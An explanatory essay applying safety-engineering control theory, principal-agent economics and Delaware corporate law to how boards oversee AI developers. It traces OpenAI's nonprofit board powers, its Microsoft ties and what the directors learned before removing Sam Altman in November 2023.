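# Corporate boards as safety controllers and the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

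## What a safety controller needs and what a board can do

A board of directors holds final legal responsibility for a company or nonprofit organisation, and it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have treated this power as a safeguard, because the directors could step in if a system looked too dangerous to release or its makers seemed too careless. The best-known test came at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose nonprofit board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The case raises the question of when a board can actually use its legal right to stop a company.

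### The control loop

Older methods in safety engineering treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which a valve sticks, an alarm stays silent and a tank bursts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that many accidents happen while every part works as designed. At one English chemical plant, programmers had written the control software to leave all settings alone and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. A sensor detected low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the cooling water had barely begun to flow. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a trickle. Nothing had broken, but the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

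Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person, body or device that acts on a process to keep it within set limits, called safety constraints. One such constraint is that a ferry must not sail with its car deck doors open. The controller's actions reach the process through actuators, which are valves and motors in a plant and mostly people in an organisation. The controller receives feedback about the state of the process and uses it to update its process model, the picture of the process on which it bases its decisions. A household thermostat, for example, has a process model that is little more than the current temperature, the target and a rule for the heater. When the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heater on. Its sensor registers the rise in temperature, and it turns the heater off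 when the room reaches the target.

Leveson takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller has to meet:

- It has a goal, which in STAMP means the safety constraints it must enforce.
- It can act, in the sense that its decisions change the state of the process.
- It has a model of the process.
- It can observe the process, and so keep the model true.

According to Leveson, accidents most often start with a process model that no longer matches the facts. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing the doors were shut. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a mismatch that developed more slowly and led to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that a catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the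 reactors. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. On the day of the explosion, everyone involved still thought a runaway reaction was impossible.

Bad feedback can make a good model inaccurate. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, the control panel showed that a valve had moved as the operators ordered when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to register power reaching the valve rather than the valve's position. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) states the general principle: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

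Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, lists four ways a control action can be unsafe, using an aircraft's automatic brakes as its example. The controller may fail to give the action, so that the brakes stay off during landing. It may give the action when doing so causes harm, as when the brakes come on during a normal takeoff. It may give the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order. Or it may stop the action too soon or continue it too long, as when the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. This last fault applies only to continuous actions, such as a freeze on releases, and not to a dismissal, which happens at a single moment.

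This applies to organizations as well as machinery. *Engineering a Safer World* arranges controllers in levels, from legislatures and regulators down through company management to operators, and each level constrains the one below. A refinery manager needs to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment. The oil company's chief executive works with less detail about each refinery but a broader view of the company. A board sits above the chief executive, so it has even less detail, and its information usually comes from the people it is supposed to control.

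Distance also causes delay. A board that meets quarterly sees the company about every thirteen weeks, while a product team can decide on a launch in days. Leveson's usual remedy for such lags is to give responsibility to someone closer to the process, which helps only if that person shares the board's goal.

The comparison with engineering is limited because employees, unlike furnaces, can resign. STAMP does allow for people who don't comply. The *STPA Handbook* warns that control is different from obedience, and in an airliner's collision-avoidance system, the main actuator is a pilot, who may not follow the system's advice. But the model only helps identify where problems might arise, and doesn't estimate how likely a workforce is to refuse an order.

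### What the law lets a board do

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's board either manages the business or directs those who do. The state's guide to the law lists long-term business plans and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions. Major transactions such as mergers need the board's approval, and some also need the stockholders' consent. The directors can set policy, including when a product may go on sale. Each director has a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to the job. Delaware courts also expect directors to set up and heed some system for reporting the company's central risks, which is known as the duty to monitor.

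Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information, so a board that fires a chief executive over safety is unlikely to lose in court. But directors act as a body, by vote, and a single director cannot order an engineer to do anything. Their strongest action, dismissing the chief executive, affects the whole company at once and does not determine which model to hold back. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, and concludes that they need an independent ally inside the company, such as an internal audit team.

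A safety controller needs a goal as well as the ability to observe and act, and a board's goal depends on the kind of organisation. Stockholders elect the board of an ordinary corporation, and its directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026). Such a board can hold back a dangerous product because a disaster would be expensive for the company. A costly delay is harder to justify when the danger falls on strangers and the company would never pay for the harm.

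A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to the mission in its founding documents. In many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their successors, so no investor can vote them out. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if directors misuse charitable assets, but they are far more likely to examine a large transaction than a product launch. As a safety controller, a nonprofit board has the clearest goal of any board. It may still be unable to act on that goal, particularly if the nonprofit owns a business whose staff and investors stand to make money, as OpenAI's came to do.

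The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between the two. It is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made conversion easier in 2020. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires their directors to balance three considerations, which it does not rank: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit.

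For thirteen years no court had said what this duty requires. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery gave the first answer on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned a sale of control, in which an ordinary corporation's directors must seek the highest price reasonably available. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the court held that a PBC's directors need not do so at the expense of the public benefit.

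The ruling gives a safety-minded board legal cover, but it does not put much pressure on a board with other priorities, because directors who must balance interests still decide how much weight each one gets. Stockholders elect those directors unless the charter provides otherwise. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance, not the people an unsafe product might injure.

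### Formal and real authority

A board can hold all of these powers and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what the organisation does. It mentions the familiar complaints that shareholders barely control the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. It explains the gap between formal and real authority by differences in what each party knows.

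The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. The first example given is a board and its management. There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at the start. The project that is best for the board may or may not be best for the managers, and at least one project is bad enough that neither side would choose without knowing more. Both sides spend effort on learning what the projects are worth. The board has probability E of learning the value of every project, and the managers have probability e.

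If the board is informed, it picks the option it prefers. If only the managers are informed, they propose the option they prefer and the board accepts. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The managers' choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the board is informed and e is the probability that the managers are. With a board of busy outsiders (E = 0.2) and full-time managers (e = 0.9), the board decides in 20% of cases and nobody decides in 8%. The managers' choice prevails in the remaining 72% (0.8 × 0.9), even though the board could lawfully overrule them every time.

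A board that rubber-stamps proposals it cannot judge need not be lazy, because it can do better by accepting them than by refusing them. Suppose its own favourite is worth 100 to it and the managers' favourite is worth 50 on average. If the board refuses everything it does not understand, it can expect 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it accepts the managers' proposals when it is uninformed, it can expect another 0.72 × 50 = 36, for a total of 56.

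The result assumes that the managers' preferred project does not harm the board, which is questionable where safety is concerned. Aghion and Tirole consider the opposite case in a footnote. Suppose one of the projects the managers might propose would leave the board worse off than doing nothing, and the managers can prove which one it is. Then even an uninformed board can use its formal authority by approving nothing until the managers show that their proposal is not the harmful one. A mandatory safety review works on the same principle and has the same weakness, because it needs evidence that the board can check rather than a manager's assurance.

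Managers may prefer to keep the board uninformed. In the model, they gain from briefing the board only if the option it prefers would give them a larger share of their best possible outcome than e, their own chance of being informed. If e is 0.9, that share has to exceed 90%, so well-informed managers who disagree even moderately with their board do better by telling it little.

Real authority also shifts downwards when superiors are too overloaded to learn much about each decision, when urgent decisions leave them no time to investigate, and when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. More supervision has a drawback, however, because managers who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects.

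The basic model covers information but not threats to quit. It does not need them because the superior's decision never leaves the subordinate worse off, on average, than if nothing had happened. A variant adds the option to quit for cases where the superior's choice would badly hurt the subordinate. Dismissing a popular chief executive or cancelling a product on which the staff's shares depend is such a choice. A fully informed board (E = 1) always gets its way in the basic model, but a real one might still lose if the people who carry out its orders would rather work elsewhere.

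### One constraint, from the boardroom to the servers

A hypothetical AI company has seven part-time directors and a new model due out in three weeks. The board's one safety constraint is that the company can't release the model before the safety review. The release decision is a reasonable focus for the board because Schuett and colleagues rank it among the most important points at which governance can reduce risk.

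Someone has to be responsible for each part of the rule. *Engineering a Safer World* recounts the loss of a Milstar military satellite to a typing error in a file of flight data. Each group of developers thought another was testing the software with the real file, but none was. In the same way, a launch can go ahead unchecked if the safety team expects the product team to hold it while the product team waits to hear from the safety team.

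The *STPA Handbook* offers a way to find such gaps. It starts from a controller's responsibilities, asks what the controller must know to meet each one, and then asks what feedback would supply that knowledge. For the imaginary board the exercise comes out roughly like this:

| The board's task | What the directors must know | Feedback that would show it | Who must carry out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
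| Decide which models need a review | What the company is training and plans to launch | A full list of models and dates, including trials and updates | The head of product |
| Hold a release until the review is complete | Whether the tests have run and what they found | Results straight from the testers, with any dissent | The engineers who open access to customers |
| Withdraw a model that went out unreviewed | Who can use the model now | Access records from the servers | The same engineers, or the cloud supplier |
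| Replace a manager who evades the rule | Whether staff obeyed earlier orders | Reports from staff and from an internal auditor | A deputy who is willing to take over |

A slide that reads "safety review complete" would not satisfy any of these rows. Like the indicator at Three Mile Island, it may show only that somebody started the process. The directors need the test results from at least one source whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch.

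Each kind of unsafe control action can occur when a board decides whether to hold a model. The board may give no order because the product team called the launch a limited trial and nobody mentioned it to the board. It may block an update that would have repaired a dangerous fault in a model already on sale. It may order the hold a day after customers gain access, or lift it after the tests have run but before anyone has read the results. It may also keep a hold in place for so long that teams learn to avoid the word "release".

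If models are released unless the directors object, a release goes ahead even when they stay silent, don't know about it or miss a meeting. If every release requires the board's consent, the model is held back in all these cases. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement like the first, in which the agent goes ahead and the principal may stop the project later at a cost. The principal then steps in only when the expected loss exceeds that cost. For an AI model, the cost rises steeply after launch as customers build on it, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), nobody can recall the copies.

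Under that second arrangement, seven part-time directors face a queue of decisions, each urgent to somebody, which are conditions in which boards rubber-stamp. The natural solution is to let a committee or a safety officer hold releases on the board's behalf. This shortens the lag, but the officer needs direct access to the directors and protection from being fired by the chief executive, or the board has only added another subordinate to the chain of command.

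The last column of the table is the easiest to neglect because the people in it normally do what the board asks. Only a conflict shows whether they will keep doing so. Suppose the company has released the model without review, it is a Sunday, and the chief executive wants to keep the model running. The directors can meet by video and vote within the hour. They then need an engineer who has the access to switch the model off and would do so on their instructions, and they need reason to think that the engineer's colleagues would still be at work on Monday.

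## 2015 to early 2023: the powers OpenAI gave its nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders planned a board with a veto over dangerous releases before the organisation had a name. In June 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, to propose an AI lab. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. In October Altman suggested a safety board, at first just himself and Musk, as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises both emails, which were exhibits at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

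Altman made the plan more specific in an email on 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) published. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This was a good design for a safety controller because a release would wait if the directors did nothing, and the researchers who had to hold it back would have accepted the rule when they took the job. Musk's reply criticised the tie to Y Combinator and the choice of a nonprofit, but did not mention the board's veto.

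### The 2016 bylaws

OpenAI, Inc. became a Delaware nonprofit corporation on 8 December 2015, and its bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry includes their full text. The bylaws cover grants, audits and indemnities but never mention safety or the release of technology, so they give the board no specific power to veto a release on safety grounds.

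The bylaws gave the directors control over who sat on the board. The serving directors were also the corporation's only "members", the people who elect and remove directors, so no donor, employee or investor had a vote. Acting as members, a majority of the directors could remove any director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning anyone.

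Stricter rules apply when the same people act as the board, for instance to dismiss the chief executive. They need either a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or the written consent of all directors. A majority can still dismiss a chief executive who sits on the board without warning, by first removing the chief executive and any allies from the board. The remaining directors are then the whole board, and they can dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent on the same day.

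The number of signatures needed for removal depended on the size of the board. The 2016 limit was seven directors, but OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. If the removal rule stayed the same, removal took five signatures when there were eight directors, and four after departures in 2023 left six.

The bylaws require little oversight. The board has to meet only once a year. A simple majority can set up a committee of directors and give it nearly all the board's powers, which could have included the power to approve releases. In his November 2015 email, Altman had also planned for two outsiders on the board. The August 2017 registration form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, then OpenAI's president.

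### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published on 9 April 2018, defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the Charter's promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The stated reason is that a race in the final stages could leave no time for safety precautions.

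The promise is a safety constraint on the whole organisation, but it is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's values, its caution and how close it was to AGI, mostly without access to its work, and the rival would have to accept the help. OpenAI also states in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society. Directors could therefore cite the same document to justify holding a model back or pressing ahead with a stronger one, which made their goal less definite than a nonprofit's usually is.

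OpenAI also declared in the Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that the directors still had the ordinary fiduciary duties of a nonprofit board and asks what loyalty to the corporation means for directors in that position.

### The capped-profit company

By 2017, OpenAI could not pay for the research it wanted to do. Its tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, mostly from donations. In July 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, or up to about 300 times OpenAI's revenue that year. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), he had pledged up to $1 billion but never came close to giving it. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of any for-profit successor. Altman, Sutskever and another co-founder,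 Greg Brockman, refused because this might give one person sole control of AGI. Musk left the board in February 2018.

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

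The August 2018 term sheet opened with a warning that investors should view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI might never make a profit, and the board owed its duties only to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their entire stake.

Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision on payouts. In March 2019, three of the eight directors were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever). The rules applied to personal stakes, not to every financial tie. The charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of the five non-employee directors, was among the investors.

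By early 2023 the main entities between the board and the business were these:

1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, which the board governed directly.
2. OpenAI GP, L.L.C., which the nonprofit owned outright. As general partner, it had the right to run the business.
3. OpenAI, L.P., which dates from 19 September 2018 and employed most of the staff. Investors and employees were its limited partners, with a claim on profits but no right to manage. It became OpenAI OpCo, LLC on 23 January 2023.
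4. OpenAI Global, LLC, which dates from 28 December 2022. Microsoft held a minority interest in it, and other OpenAI entities held the rest.

The nonprofit held control through OpenAI GP (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), so it did not need a large financial stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the October 2025 restructuring that replaced this arrangement, puts the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, based on reports from 2023. The nonprofit also had the right to all profits above the caps.

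OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argues for this design. GPT-3, the language model of 2020, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Donations could not cover such growth, and without investors OpenAI would have fallen behind companies that had no commitment to safety. Full control of a lab with little influence would not have let the board make AI much safer. Former employees who later supported Musk's lawsuit also called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard". Investors in an ordinary startup usually take board seats and can push out directors who delay a product, but OpenAI's investors could not.

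Some people close to the project had doubts from the start. Holden Karnofsky, one of the five outside directors in 2019, was "irked" by the 2017 move towards a for-profit, according to a message to Musk from his aide Shivon Zilis about a talk with Altman. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that investors might press too hard in the wrong directions. Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, read the 2018 term sheet and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". Karpathy and Birchall both worked for Musk, and Karpathy was arguing for a merger with Tesla, but his point about investors did not depend on that.

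### What the board could order

On paper the board had a long list of control actions. Most of them needed somebody else to carry them out:

| Control action | What the rules required | Who would have to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a director | Written consent of a majority of directors | Nobody outside the board |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A vote at a meeting with notice, or every director's written consent | A successor, and staff willing to work for that person |
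| Hold back or withdraw a model | A resolution under the board's general authority | The company's managers and engineers, and Microsoft for any copy it held |
| Refuse a payout to investors | A vote of the directors without a stake | The company's finance staff |
| Declare that OpenAI has reached AGI | A board decision | Microsoft, which would lose its rights to the new technology |
| Stop competing and assist a rival | A decision to apply the Charter | OpenAI's researchers, and the rival |

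Removing a director was the only board action that took effect with the directors' signatures alone. The board's most dependable power was therefore over its own membership, which did not give it direct control of the servers.

Dismissing the chief executive was the strongest action the board could take against the company itself. The board needed no reason to do so, and the bylaws put the chief executive in charge of the whole business. But dismissal would not by itself stop the training runs and launches already under way, which the successor would inherit. Directors worried about one model would have to find a new chief executive who would hold it back and could also retain the staff.

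The board might have used pay as a milder way to influence the chief executive, since the bylaws required it to approve his compensation. But Altman took no equity in OpenAI. He told Musk in 2018 that he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". Having no equity gave him less financial reason to rush a release, although it also left the board with little compensation to adjust.

The board had the legal power to block an individual release. The bylaws gave it ultimate direction of everything the nonprofit did, and this authority extended to the business through OpenAI GP. But the directors had to learn of a release in time and choose to intervene. The 2016 bylaws did not require the board's consent for releases, require anyone to notify the directors, or name an officer who could stop a launch on their behalf. Fan and Nguyen mention a safety board that reviewed deployments, but OpenAI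 ran it jointly with Microsoft, and it was not a committee of the nonprofit's directors. A plan that OpenAI published on 18 December 2023, a month after the crisis, explicitly allowed the board to reverse executives' safety decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023).

The missing procedure mattered less in 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees in its new company and intended to develop technology rather than commercial products. But it then launched GPT-3 in June 2020 and began selling access to its models, added the programming model Codex in August 2021, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months ChatGPT had over 100 million users, and the directors were overseeing a consumer business under rules written for a research charity.

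### Microsoft's money and computers

OpenAI relied on other companies' computers from early on. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years, and the two discussed moving from Amazon to Microsoft. Musk wrote that "gifts are only as good as the T&C" (terms and conditions) and wanted to see the contract first.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion as part of a deal to supply the computing that OpenAI needed. In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied privately the next month that OpenAI could not match DeepMind, Google's AI lab, without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed to offer them with the least compromise. He wrote that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products,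 but that OpenAI could still release its work as it liked.

Altman was right that OpenAI kept its freedom to release models, but it had given up part of its power to withdraw them. If the board had ordered GPT-3 offline, OpenAI could have shut down its own service but would have had to persuade Microsoft to do the same.

Later that October Altman asked Musk for advice on a second Microsoft investment, and two years later the press reported advanced talks about another. Fan and Nguyen quote a November 2023 report that put Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion, and they give a figure of $13.75 billion after a further funding round in October 2024. Much of this was cloud computing rather than cash. According to a report they cite from the day after Altman's removal, OpenAI had received only a fraction of a $10 billion investment. Microsoft could therefore still slow or dispute much of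 the support OpenAI was counting on.

Microsoft's formal rights were narrow. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and the profit cap applied to it. Its licences did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached that point. Few boards can end their largest investor's access to the company's most valuable technology by making a factual judgment. But the threshold for AGI was very high, and Microsoft would keep its rights to a dangerous model that fell well short of it.

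OpenAI maintains that Microsoft never controlled it, and this is true of formal authority. It is harder to determine how much real authority Microsoft had. Microsoft built customised supercomputers to train OpenAI's models, and a board that fell out with Microsoft would have had to replace them or do without. A commentator told Fortune (2023) during the crisis that investors had little say under OpenAI's governance structure, but "a lot to say because they provide the capital".

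### Equity for the staff

Altman originally planned to give researchers a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He expected this to remove some of the conflict of interest. The 2019 structure instead gave staff a stake in OpenAI itself, because OpenAI was competing for researchers with much richer companies. The limits on financial stakes applied to the directors but not to the staff who would have to carry out their orders.

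Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from them. The price depends on what investors expect at the time. A board decision that alarmed investors could therefore cost employees a lot of money long before OpenAI made any profit, and the events of November 2023 did endanger such a sale.

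The staff had signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their stakes. Such an agreement could help the board answer a complaint about lost profits, but it did not oblige anyone to keep working at OpenAI. During the founders' quarrel over control in 2017, Musk had argued that Brockman and Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. The two disagreed because they expected the company to be much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

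## 2022 to November 2023: what the board was told

OpenAI's directors could not use these powers without knowing what the company was doing. Four of them removed Altman in November 2023, and two have since testified about how little they knew. Helen Toner, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, said she was used to the board being poorly informed. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Altman denies being dishonest, and most of the witnesses against him either lost their board seats in the dispute or now work for other AI companies.

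### The witnesses

In late 2023 the public relied mainly on journalists' anonymous sources. Those reports show what people around OpenAI believed at the time, but some of those beliefs have found little support since. For example, early stories linked Altman's removal to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning. Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later gave other reasons under oath, mainly concerns about Altman's honesty and how he dealt with the board and his executives. Later evidence better supports a March 2024 report by Isaac (2024), a New York Times journalist, that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had gone to the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before it acted.

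Toner gave a detailed account under her own name on a podcast in May 2024. She knew what the directors had and had not heard, which no outside journalist could know, but she also had a controversial decision to defend.

Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had some reason to protect OpenAI, yet he stood by his accusation that Altman had lied, which makes the accusation somewhat more credible. However, his memory was poor, and he could not say exactly who had asked him for evidence or when.

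In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on memos that Sutskever had compiled and, as Tech Brew reports, more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former head of safety at OpenAI. Documents from the time are usually better evidence than memories, although Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026), but no single decisive document. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger and harsh critic of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious.

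The trial followed within weeks, and jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Much of it was already public because the court had unsealed parts of their 2025 depositions, as the newsletter Sources reported. Sworn testimony carries more weight than a podcast because a witness who lies risks prosecution. However, Toner's testimony does not independently confirm what she said on the podcast, since both are her own account.

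Two other witnesses had a more limited view. Shivon Zilis sat on the board until 2023, but she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her testimony is evidence of the pressures inside the company, not of what anyone told the directors.

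When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He has also given more specific answers to some of the accusations.

### ChatGPT and the startup fund

Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner was not surprised, because the directors often knew little about what was going on. Toner concluded that Altman had little interest in helping them oversee the company. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, also reports her saying that the board found out through social media.

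Zilis remembered a stronger reaction. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Toner and Zilis had different loyalties but agree on the main point, so this complaint is among the better supported.

Altman had broken no rule in the 2016 bylaws. OpenAI already sold access to its language models, so a chat service built on one may have seemed too small a step to bring to the board. But the directors could not have delayed its release or attached conditions without hearing about it before the public did.

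The complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, concerns a possible conflict of interest. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. At the trial, Altman replied that he had been its general partner, the party that controls a fund, only temporarily. He said he took the role because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI, and that he never received money from the fund, as Lopatto reports.

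That reply addresses the suspicion that Altman was enriching himself, but Toner's complaint was that he had not disclosed his role. OpenAI's rule on voting by directors with a financial stake could work only if the directors knew about one another's interests. It isn't clear that control of the fund would have counted as a stake, but the other directors could not consider the question while they were unaware that Altman controlled it.

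The New Yorker also reports that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both thought it necessary. The board was alarmed to learn that he had in effect appointed a second board to supervise him. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, all three men confirm that there was an agreement. Brockman calls it informal and says that Altman offered it unprompted. Altman disputes the description of it as a secret deal and says he took the job only because the others asked him to.

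### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed new models before release. OpenAI's directors depended on others to tell them which models the DSB had reviewed and what it had found.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In her testimony she said the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and compared building AI models to alchemy because there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. Part-time directors could not do such tests themselves, so at a minimum they needed to know whether the reviewers had finished their work and had any doubts.

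The most specific accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in the weeks before the removal. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. AIChief and Futurism's *Under Oath* both report that she answered "No" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo to the directors, writing that Altman had misrepresented the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive.

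Musk's lawyer went further and argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed that the lawyer could prove the facts. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

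Murati's testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman told her something false, but it does not establish that the model skipped its review. Altman said it to her rather than to the directors, but it still mattered to the board because Murati was one of the executives who would have had to hold the model back. An executive who believes the lawyers have waived a review has no reason to stop the launch or warn anyone.

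In an earlier case, according to The New Yorker, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Mowshowitz describes it as an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft was testing without the DSB's approval. McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that people had ignored the episode.

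Mowshowitz argues that the test had permanent effects because it helped put "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's early chatbot, into the training data of later models. The evidence about what the board heard is weaker than it is for ChatGPT, because it comes from a magazine's reconstruction of a corridor conversation. If the account is right, Microsoft had bypassed a review body that it helped to run, and OpenAI's directors could not object because they did not know. Altman was the person best placed to report the release to them, though he had not made it himself.

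### How four directors became a majority

Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd left the board in 2023. Six directors remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

With nine directors, removing one required a majority of five signatures. Sutskever and the three outsiders would have been one short and needed to win over Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. With six directors, a majority was four, so they needed no one else.

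Sutskever said in his deposition, and again at the trial according to Bloomberg Government, that he had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He remembered that a series of rapid board departures changed this, but not who had left or why.

The four directors had a fragile majority. If any one of them had changed their mind, the attempt would have ended. It would also have failed if two new directors had joined and sided with Altman, because removal would again have taken five signatures on a board of eight. The four therefore had a reason to act before the board filled its vacancies, whether or not they had finished checking the evidence.

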